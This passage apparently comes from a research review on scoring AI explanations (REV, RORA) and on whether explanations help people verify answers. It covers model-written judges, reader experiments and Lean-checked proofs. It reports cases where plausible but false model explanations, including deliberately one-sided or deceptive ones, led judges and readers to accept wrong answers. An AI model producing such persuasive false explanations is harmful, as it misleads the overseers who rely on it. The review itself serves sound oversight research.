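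Chen and colleagues compared explanations from several sources on ECQA. Human explanations averaged 0.79, and those from a model that had been told the correct answer averaged 0.78. A model that chose its own answer and then explained it averaged 0.58, and one that explained before answering averaged 0.56. Vacuous explanations scored low, as the score's design guarantees. Crowd workers rated explanations for 230 of the questions and ranked the four non-vacuous sources in the same order. LAS and rationale quality reversed the order of the last two.

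The workers did not rate the vacuous explanations, because Chen and colleagues had already trained them to recognise these. The instructions also warned workers that the answer could be wrong but told them to ignore this. So the agreement suggests that REV measures roughly what people mean by added information, but it can't show whether a high score helps anyone spot a wrong answer.

### Label leakage and RORA

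REV works less well when the baseline already reveals the answer. If g' assigns the answer a probability of 0.98 from the baseline alone, even a perfect explanation can score only 0.02. The risk is greater when there are few possible labels, as in natural language inference, where the word "indicates" in a baseline almost reveals that the label is entailment. Human explanations in e-SNLI averaged only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's template-like explanations, but the low ceiling may have contributed.

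Jiang and colleagues found another weakness in REV. An explanation that only restated the question scored 0.436, higher than the human explanations on any of their datasets. The likely reason is that REV's evaluators receive the question and answer only as one merged sentence, so repeating the question helps them identify which part is the answer. It would not help a human reader, who already has the question.

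Their own score, RORA, tries to remove the effect of leaked answers in three steps:

1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to reason, it relies on words that give the answer away, and the researchers calculate which words influenced it most.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. For example, one copy of an explanation might end with "the answer is true" and another with "the answer is false". Both copies keep the original correct label.
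3. The final evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in some copies but not in others. The leaked words now point in conflicting directions, so the evaluator should learn to ignore them.

RORA is then the logarithm of the probability that this evaluator assigns to the answer, minus the logarithm of the probability that a model reading only the question assigns to it. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written explanation includes the facts that he is a person and that people can ride horses. A good metric should give such explanations about the same score with or without "The answer is True" at the end, and a much higher score than texts that contain only the answer.

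| Score | Human explanation | Human explanation plus the answer | Vacuous explanation | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| Rationale quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Only RORA works as intended. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer, and LAS is undefined in two columns because every explanation leaks, which leaves the non-leaking group empty. RORA also correlated better with human ratings of individual model-written explanations, at 0.36 against 0.05 for REV. Its results are less clear on ECQA, where vacuous explanations scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for CoS-E's human-written ones. The raters for both RORA and REV were told not to judge the answer against their own knowledge of the world.

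### High scores for wrong answers

REV's main limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can reward an explanation of a wrong answer if the explanation supports that answer with relevant new information. REV does not measure whether the information is true.

One of their examples asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day. The correct answer is "get tired", and an explanation that did little more than repeat this answer scored 1.36. When the researchers added noise to the input, the model answered "backache" and defined it as being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line. That explanation scored 1.33.

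The pattern also held without added noise. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning of two large models of the time, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, on commonsense questions. Most scores were positive, and their distributions were similar for right and wrong answers. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%, but LaMDA's reasoning had the higher average score, 0.99 against 0.92. *READER* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that judges whether a text was written by AI and explains its verdict. A classifier that read only the explanation, with the words naming the verdict masked, recovered 99.9% of the correct verdicts and 97.8% of the wrong ones.

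A better evaluator would not remove the problem. In an invented example, a driver asks whether a 20-tonne lorry may cross a bridge. The model answers yes and explains that engineers strengthened the bridge in 2019 and raised its limit to 40 tonnes. In fact nobody has strengthened the bridge, and its limit is 18 tonnes. The explanation is new, specific and relevant, so it might raise the evaluator's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and score 0.59. If the engineers had done the work, the question, answer and explanation would have exactly the same wording. As with the two explanations of the cleaning contract, no score calculated from the texts alone could distinguish the true explanation from the false one.

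An evaluator may still penalise falsehoods that conflict with what it learned in training, but it does not do so reliably, even for everyday facts. Chen and colleagues scored sentences from a knowledge base that mentioned the correct answer without explaining it. These averaged 0.26, while human explanations of the same questions averaged 1.14. But when the question was where to put a car near your house, the false sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the human explanation, which scored 0.48.

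Chen and colleagues reply that REV was never meant to replace accuracy. They call the two "orthogonal" and recommend reporting both. This is reasonable for a developer comparing models on questions with known answers, since accuracy measures how often each model is right and REV measures how much new information its explanations add.

An overseer is deciding about a single answer and doesn't know whether it is right. At best, they know how often the model is right on similar questions. A high score should make them more confident only if high scores are more common among right answers than among wrong ones:

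odds that the answer is right, given the score = odds before seeing the score × (how common the score is among right answers ÷ how common it is among wrong answers)

If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 and the score should not change an overseer's confidence in the answer. With GPT-3's accuracy of 77%, that confidence should be about 77% both before and after seeing the score. An overseer who has no accuracy figure for this kind of question lacks even that initial estimate. Rationale quality can penalise explanations that lead to a wrong answer, but only because somebody has supplied the right answer.

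### Newer scores

Several later scores also compare probabilities. *Chart-RVR* (2025) measures how much a model's reasoning about a chart raises a larger model's probability for the correct answer. It has no vacuous baseline and reports the figure only for questions that the model answered correctly. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measures support for whichever answer the reasoning favours. It therefore needs no known correct answer, but reasoning that favours a wrong answer can score well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) returns to simulatability but has the second model predict the answer to a related question instead of the original, which makes restating the original answer much less useful.

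Other researchers ask a large language model to do the rating. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) notes that REV and RORA need evaluators trained for each task, while a general-purpose judge needs no such training but may hallucinate. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, the judge rates both how informative and how misleading an explanation is, but rating how misleading it is requires knowing the true label.

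*Believing without Seeing* (2025) adds outside evidence. Its informativeness test has GPT-4o list any new information in an explanation, and counts the explanation as informative if the list isn't empty. A separate score, visual fidelity, turns the explanation's claims about an image into questions and has a model answer them by looking at the image. In the bridge example, this would be like checking the weight limit on the sign. The score depends on that model's accuracy, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a low score may mean the model misread the evidence.

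### Judges that read the explanation

A language model can also use an explanation to judge directly whether an answer is right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten judges with and without the reasoning behind an answer. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw the reasoning (about 8%, down from 29%), but it also rejected more right ones (about 44%, up from 9%). These percentages are recalculated from the paper's figures, which are shares of all answers. Strong judges can evidently find errors in reasoning, though not reliably. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than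 Qwen3-8B, every judge accepted more wrong answers.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, varied the explanations but not the answers. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, which they could see. On average, adding an ordinary explanation raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 57.6% to 70.3%, and the share of right answers from 76.7% to 87.4%. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers in general, but did not clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so that figure alone would hide most of the damage.

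Vacuous explanations instead made the judges slightly less willing to accept answers. The explanations that misled them had content specific to the question, which the three criteria require and REV rewards. Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, went against the trend and rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation. Instructing judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect varied between models. It raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0. Knowing the subject did not fully protect the judges. On a set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

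## The theory that an explanation helps only if it makes checking cheaper

Cai and colleagues tested models as judges, and these generally accepted more answers, right and wrong, when an explanation came with them. Experiments on people have often had the same result, and Fok and Weld (2023) offer a simple reason in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. A person can verify an answer, or determine whether it is correct, without understanding how the model reached it.

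### Doing better than either alone

Fok and Weld's standard is complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. A lower standard, such as whether the person does better with the AI's help, can mislead. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, an explanation that persuades the person to accept all of the AI's answers will raise their accuracy to 90%, but the AI would have done equally well without them.

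The person can beat the AI only by recognising some of its errors. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people see whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the AI's correct answers and classify the other images unaided, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, which is two percentage points better than working alone.

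Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI only claims that a maze has a route to the exit, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and look for walls. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick. Checking the drawn route can confirm that the maze has a route but can't rule one out, because the maze may have another route even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

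They then reviewed 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow verification and the pairs did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanations allowed verification and the pairs did achieve it. In the other three, two of which come from a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the pairs achieved it both with explanations and when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, at a time when the results were already public. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. That supports the claim that explanations rarely help, but not Fok and Weld's reason for it.

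### Why many tasks don't allow verification

Highlighted text lets a reader verify some answers but not others. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify his birthplace. But if the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld use the review example to show how an AI can make a bad decision for a credible reason. An AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. A reader who notices the bad reason may wrongly reject the answer, and even a careful reader will have to solve the problem from scratch.

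Some answers cannot be verified when they are given. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so no explanation can settle it.

Verification also depends on the reader. Fok and Weld borrow a set of conditions from psychologists who studied when one group member can convince the others of a correct solution. The group must share a language or system of rules and have enough information. Those who could not find the solution must know enough to recognise it, and the member who found it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. These conditions usually hold for Sudoku puzzles but not for loan decisions.

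Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. In the cleaning-contract example, the lawyer's remark produced the answer in explanation E, but the manager could still verify it by reading clause 12.3. Conversely, a printout of all the numerical weights in a large model would be perfectly faithful but useless for checking anything.

### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

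Fok and Weld distinguish two meanings of "appropriate reliance", which many researchers aim for instead of complementary performance. Under outcome-graded reliance, a person should accept the AI's answer if it turns out to be right and reject it otherwise. Under strategy-graded reliance, a person should accept the answer if the AI is more likely than they are to be right, given what they know at the time.

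They prefer the second meaning. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one later does. The outcome-graded standard requires a lender to accept one prediction and reject the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart. Or suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure should clearly defer to the AI, but the outcome-graded standard counts this as inappropriate whenever the AI is wrong.

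Wrong acceptance is graded by outcome, so even a reader who sensibly always defers to a very accurate model will score 100%. A high figure shows that the explanations failed to help readers pick out the errors, but it doesn't prove that the readers were careless.

### When a check is worth its cost

People may also skip checks they could have made. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose strategically whether to check, weighing the effort against the benefits. They tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right for 80% of the mazes. In some conditions it also showed its path, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

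A highlighted path reduced wrong acceptance in the largest mazes (50 × 50 cells) but had no clear effect in the 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes. In small mazes, people could solve the problem about as easily as they could check the path. When the AI wrote out its path as directions ("left, left, up, right, down"), wrong acceptance was about the same as with no explanation, even in the largest mazes. The directions and the highlighted path contained the same information, so the difference probably came from the effort of using it. Many free-text explanations require similar effort, because the reader has to match each statement to something in a document or a program.

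Other results fit the theory. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants in that condition accepted a wrong answer. In the last study, participants gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted paths than for written ones. But the mazes were a low-stakes game, and every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas a false premise in a prose explanation often looks just like a true one.

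The trade-off can be expressed as a simple inequality. A check is worth making if

`chance of error × loss avoided × chance of detection > cost of checking`

The chance of detection is the probability that the check will expose an error if there is one. For the cleaning contract, suppose that 10% of the model's answers to such questions are wrong, that acting on a wrong answer would cost the company £500, and that the manager's time is worth £60 an hour. The other figures in the table are also invented.

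| Check | Cost | Chance of detection | Expected saving | Smallest loss that justifies the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation B: research the customs of the cleaning trade | £180 (3 hours) | 5% | £2.50 | £36,000 |
| Explanation C: read clause 12.3 | £2 (2 minutes) | 80% | £40 | £25 |
| No explanation: read the whole contract | £60 (1 hour) | 95% | £47.50 | About £630 |

With only a "yes", the manager should accept the answer unchecked, because reading the whole contract costs more than it saves on average. The same is true with B, because checking it costs three times as much as reading the contract and would rarely expose an error. With C, the manager should check, because two minutes of reading saves an average of £40. If the possible loss were more than about £3,900, the manager would do better to read the whole contract, and C would matter much less.

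Fewer checks are worthwhile when a model is more accurate. If only 1% of answers were wrong, reading clause 12.3 would be worthwhile only if a mistake would lose more than £250, and reading the whole contract only if it would lose more than about £6,300. Cheap checks therefore become more important as models improve, because overseers will have good reason to skip the expensive ones.

People act on their own estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong, and an explanation can lower that estimate without making the answer more likely to be right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a model's explanation trusted the AI more and detected fewer of its errors than people who had only the source document. They also accepted more of the answers that the AI had synthesised, which the researchers think may be because they wanted to avoid a difficult check. In *Human Decision-Making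 with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also increased reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

### What the theory implies for the three criteria

New information gives the reader another claim to check. The claim helps if it is easier to check than the answer and if the answer becomes doubtful when the claim is false. B meets neither condition. An explanation with five new claims may be worse than one with a single claim, because the reader has to check all five or guess which one matters.

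Specific evidence helps most with checking because the reader then knows where to look. But the reader must be able to reach the evidence and understand it. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists obstacles that make checking harder in poorer settings, including paywalls, unreliable connections, expensive mobile data and a lack of local reference works. A citation of a paywalled journal meets the criterion for both a university researcher and someone who can't open it, but it makes checking easier only for the researcher.

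Avoiding restatement spares the reader empty text but doesn't give them a way to check the answer. B avoids restatement, yet the manager can check the answer no better than if it were a bare "yes".

So the criteria omit what matters most under this theory, which is how much effort it takes to test the explanation and how likely that test is to expose a wrong answer. Both depend on the reader's skills and access as well as on the text.

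### Computer-checked proof as the limiting case

Formal proofs are the extreme case of easy verification. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone, generally using a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person can use Lean, the most popular software for this among mathematicians, to confirm that a proof is valid without following any of its steps.

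AI models produced many such proofs in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had created with its model Claude. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean code and no paper explaining them in ordinary language. A day later, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative said they had "full confidence" in the proof.

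People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave it to humans to manage. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean accidentally includes zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

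A Lean expert can spot the zero in seconds, but other statements are much harder to read. In October, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. The formal statement can also differ from the paper's. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Comparator, a tool for Lean, makes checking statements more manageable. It takes the statement and the proof as separate modules, along with a list of permitted axioms, so that people know which part they need to read.

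The computer also does not check any prose that accompanies the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the argument in OpenAI's written paper. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who wants to know whether the written argument is correct has to check it separately. So even in mathematics, verifying an answer does not verify the reasons that a model gives for it in prose.

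Verification doesn't produce understanding either. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI tools make it much easier for people to write a paper that solves a major open problem they don't understand. The committee worries that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own results. For the 2027 conference, it requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

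### Where the theory is too narrow

People learn from explanations, which is one reason to want more than verification. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them "to do all sorts of new things". A Lean certificate alone would not give them those ideas. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and does not consider himself to know that they are true until he has studied them. An overseer who only has to decide whether to rely on a theorem can set a lower standard than someone who wants to extend it.

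Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that explanations may be useful for learning, debugging and audits. A developer debugging a model wants to know why it errs and whether it will err again, so faithfulness matters much more to the developer than to the manager with the contract.

An explanation can also help people contest a decision, even when the prediction behind it is accurate. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a reader imagines an AI that advises against a loan because the applicant, who is trans, has less job security. The prediction may be accurate, but a loan officer might still grant the loan because that reason is unacceptable. An explanation that only helped the officer verify the risk of default would leave out the reason to object.

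Guo and colleagues dispute the theory even for individual decisions. They begin with an ideal reasoner who knows how inputs, answers and outcomes are statistically related. If an explanation is computed only from the input and the model's answer, and the reasoner already has both, then

`R(input, answer, explanation) = R(input, answer)`

where R is the best performance that the reasoner can expect with that information. The explanation adds nothing. If it helps real people, it must do so by helping them use information that they already had but could not fully exploit. This result doesn't cover an explanation that brings in a document the reader has never seen. Zhu and colleagues found that making explanations more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones required outside information of this kind, suited to the subject.

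This is compatible with Fok and Weld, since making checking easier is one way to help people use what they have. But Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can also help without verifying anything. For example, a notice that a model is often unreliable might lead people to rely more on their own knowledge. In terms of the inequality, the notice raises the reader's estimate of the chance of error, so more checks seem worth making even though they are no easier to make.

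Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when people saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI, and by 8 points when they saw similar reviews. But highlighting random words also raised accuracy by 7 points, so much of the benefit may not have come from the information in the highlights. Fok and Weld list the same experiment as a failure. The two findings are compatible because Guo and colleagues compare people with and without the explanation, while Fok and Weld ask whether a person and the AI together do better than either alone.

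The theory can mostly accommodate partial checks. Fok and Weld describe verification as a spectrum, and expect that drawing 90% of the route through a maze could still save enough effort to help. The inequality covers such cases because the chance of detection can be below 100%. In the table, a manager who reads clause 12.3 misses one error in five, but the check is still well worth two minutes. However, a manager who finds the clause exactly as described may treat the whole answer as verified and never look for the clause that overrides it.

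## Experiments in which readers have only the explanation

In most experiments on AI explanations, readers have no source document to check, unlike the manager in the invented example, who can look up clause 12.3 of the contract. They see a question, a model's answer and perhaps an explanation, and must decide from these and their own knowledge whether the answer is right. Many real overseers are in the same position.

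Researchers who run such an experiment use questions whose right answers they know, show the explanation to only some readers, and count separately how many right and wrong answers each group accepts. They count separately because overall accuracy can rise even when readers get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, readers without an explanation accept 60% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures by 15 percentage points. If half the answers are wrong, the readers' accuracy stays at 52.5%. If 90% of the answers are right, their accuracy rises from 58.5% to 70.5%, although the explanation has only made them more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

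Asking people how much they trust an explanation, or having them predict the AI's answer from it, is easier than studying their actual decisions. Gajos, Glassman and their co-authors compared these methods and found that results on the prediction tasks did not indicate how well people made decisions with the AI's help.

### An AI about as accurate as its readers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier results in which people did better with an AI's help than without it, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right about 51% of the time alone and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

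Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a written argument of at most two sentences for the LSAT questions. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for right answers from an exam preparation book and wrote matching ones for the wrong answers. Participants earned a bonus for beating the AI on the reviews, so they had a reason not to copy it.

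On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without an explanation and 88% with highlights supporting the AI's answer. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT.

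On the book reviews, however, the highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and begun to rely on the AI less. An overseer rarely gets such prompt feedback.

Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. Of those who mentioned using explanations of reviews, 17% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Only 2% of the LSAT participants did so, perhaps because checking an argument takes more work than glancing at highlighted words. The researchers concluded that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing". Highlights chosen by a person did not help significantly more than the AI's own, although more participants called them useful and the researchers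 had expected better explanations to help.

### Placebo explanations and longer ones

If explanations work partly by persuasion, even an empty one might persuade. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher added "because I'm in a rush". But 93% also agreed when the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which is no reason to go first, since everyone at the machine has to make copies.

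Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations in a mock nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

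This is suggestive, but the groups were tiny, and all the participants had a background in IT. If the explanations had no effect, a gap of four to none between two groups of ten would arise about 9% of the time. The placebo also had some content, because it included the claim that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", which could reasonably sway somebody planning a diet. Three people who rejected the salad still mentioned the algorithm's claim that the salad would give a better result. Because there was no correct lunch, the experiment measured trust and compliance, but not whether people accepted wrong recommendations.

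Poor explanations can also reduce trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used a system that classified images. When its explanations made little sense to them, they significantly underestimated its accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. The two results may be compatible, because placebo text seems most likely to raise trust when readers have nothing to compare it with. People who can see an image may notice that an explanation of it is odd, but a fluent sentence about an algorithm they can't see gives them no such sign.

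Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran larger experiments, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, to test whether longer explanations have a similar effect. They used trivia questions and multiple-choice questions from a wide range of school and professional subjects. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its own answer, then had it explain that answer. In total, 301 people read the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Few of them could have answered the multiple-choice questions unaided, so their estimates depended mostly on the explanations.

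People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Length could hardly have indicated accuracy, because the researchers fixed the answer first and then instructed the model to write explanations of different lengths. The result shows that people treated length as evidence when it wasn't. It doesn't show that padding alone persuades people, because some of the longer explanations may have contained more facts.

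Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to have the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's recorded confidence, readers' estimates came closer to the models' true accuracy, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording helped because it gave readers information about the model that they could not otherwise have known. It did not make the reasons any easier to check, and it would not help when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

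A model's explanations can also mislead readers who are willing to believe them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) report in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Answers before and after reading

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation helps people answer a question themselves. Workers answered a question, read an explanation by one of three models and answered again. They did not see the model's answer, although some explanations gave it away. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, and OpenBookQA, which has multiple-choice science questions. Five workers answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer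 to sort each explanation into three classes.

| Class | Before reading | After reading | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsure | Right | Right | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The "not useful" class, whose explanations Joshi and colleagues describe as misleading, combines readers who were right until they read the explanation with readers who were wrong all along. On StrategyQA, the majority was right after reading in 65% of cases (17.8% plus 47.2%). Before reading, it had been right in between 47% of cases, if every "not useful" case began with a wrong answer, and 82%, if every one began with a right answer. The explanations helped considerably at the first extreme and did great harm at the second, and the published percentages are compatible with either. No group thought about the question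 twice without an explanation, so the percentages also don't show how many answers would have changed from a second look alone.

Another part of the study shows that explanations misled some readers. Workers answered related questions before and after reading an explanation of the original question. For example, one original question was whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland, and a related one was whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Workers often did worse on the related questions after reading explanations from the "not useful" class.

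A model's accuracy poorly predicted whether its explanations helped. On StrategyQA, a version of T5 was the most accurate of the three models, with 67% of its answers correct, but it also had the largest share of "not useful" explanations (44%). GPT-3 had the smallest share (26%), though only 60% of its answers were correct. All three models are obsolete, so the exact percentages now matter less than the lack of a connection between accuracy and usefulness.

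The study also tested the criteria themselves by having workers judge each StrategyQA explanation on eight properties, including new information, factual accuracy, conciseness and whether it gave the answer away. The researchers then estimated how each property was related to whether the reader answered correctly afterwards, allowing for whether the reader had been right before. Converted from log odds, their estimates for new information on its own put the chance of a right answer at about 33% when the explanation added some and 37% when it did not. The chance was about 37% for concise explanations and 33% for the others.

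New information helped more in combination with other properties. Four of the five most helpful pairs of properties included it, for example with conciseness or good grammar, but the most helpful pair was good grammar and giving the answer away. These results are uncertain because each pair's estimated effect was smaller than its margin of uncertainty, and workers agreed only slightly about which explanations contained anything new. But it makes sense that giving the answer away would help most in a test that counts right answers. It helps only when the model is right, and readers who have only the explanation don't know when the model is right.

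A false explanation can also count as useful. One StrategyQA question asks whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement in Black American art and writing that peaked in the 1920s. The answer is yes. The model wrote that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s, which is more than two centuries too early, and that Capone was born in 1888. This explanation does well on the criteria because it adds new information, gives specific dates and restates nothing. It also moved readers from the wrong answer to the right one.

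Another question was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, better known as Ja Rule. The correct answer is no, because the two have a famous feud. The explanation was that Atkins had recorded with 50 Cent and had a reputation for being "a good friend". It was just as specific as the one about Capone, but this time readers answered wrongly. A reader who didn't already know about the Harlem Renaissance or the feud could not have told which of the two explanations to follow.

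### Arguments on one side and on both

The explanations in these studies were mostly short, and none came from a reasoning model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of text that users of such models see. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow some of the mathematics, physics and chemistry in an Indian engineering entrance exam but could rarely solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, by DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

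The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also read the full reasoning trace, and the third read a summary of it by a different model. The fourth read a one-sided explanation by another model, which was told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. The difference in the table is in percentage points, and it would be zero if readers could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

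| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | not asked |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

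The figures for wrong answers can be checked against another table in the paper, which gives each group's accuracy and its recall, another name for the share of right answers accepted. When half the answers are wrong,

`wrong acceptance = 100% + recall − 2 × accuracy`

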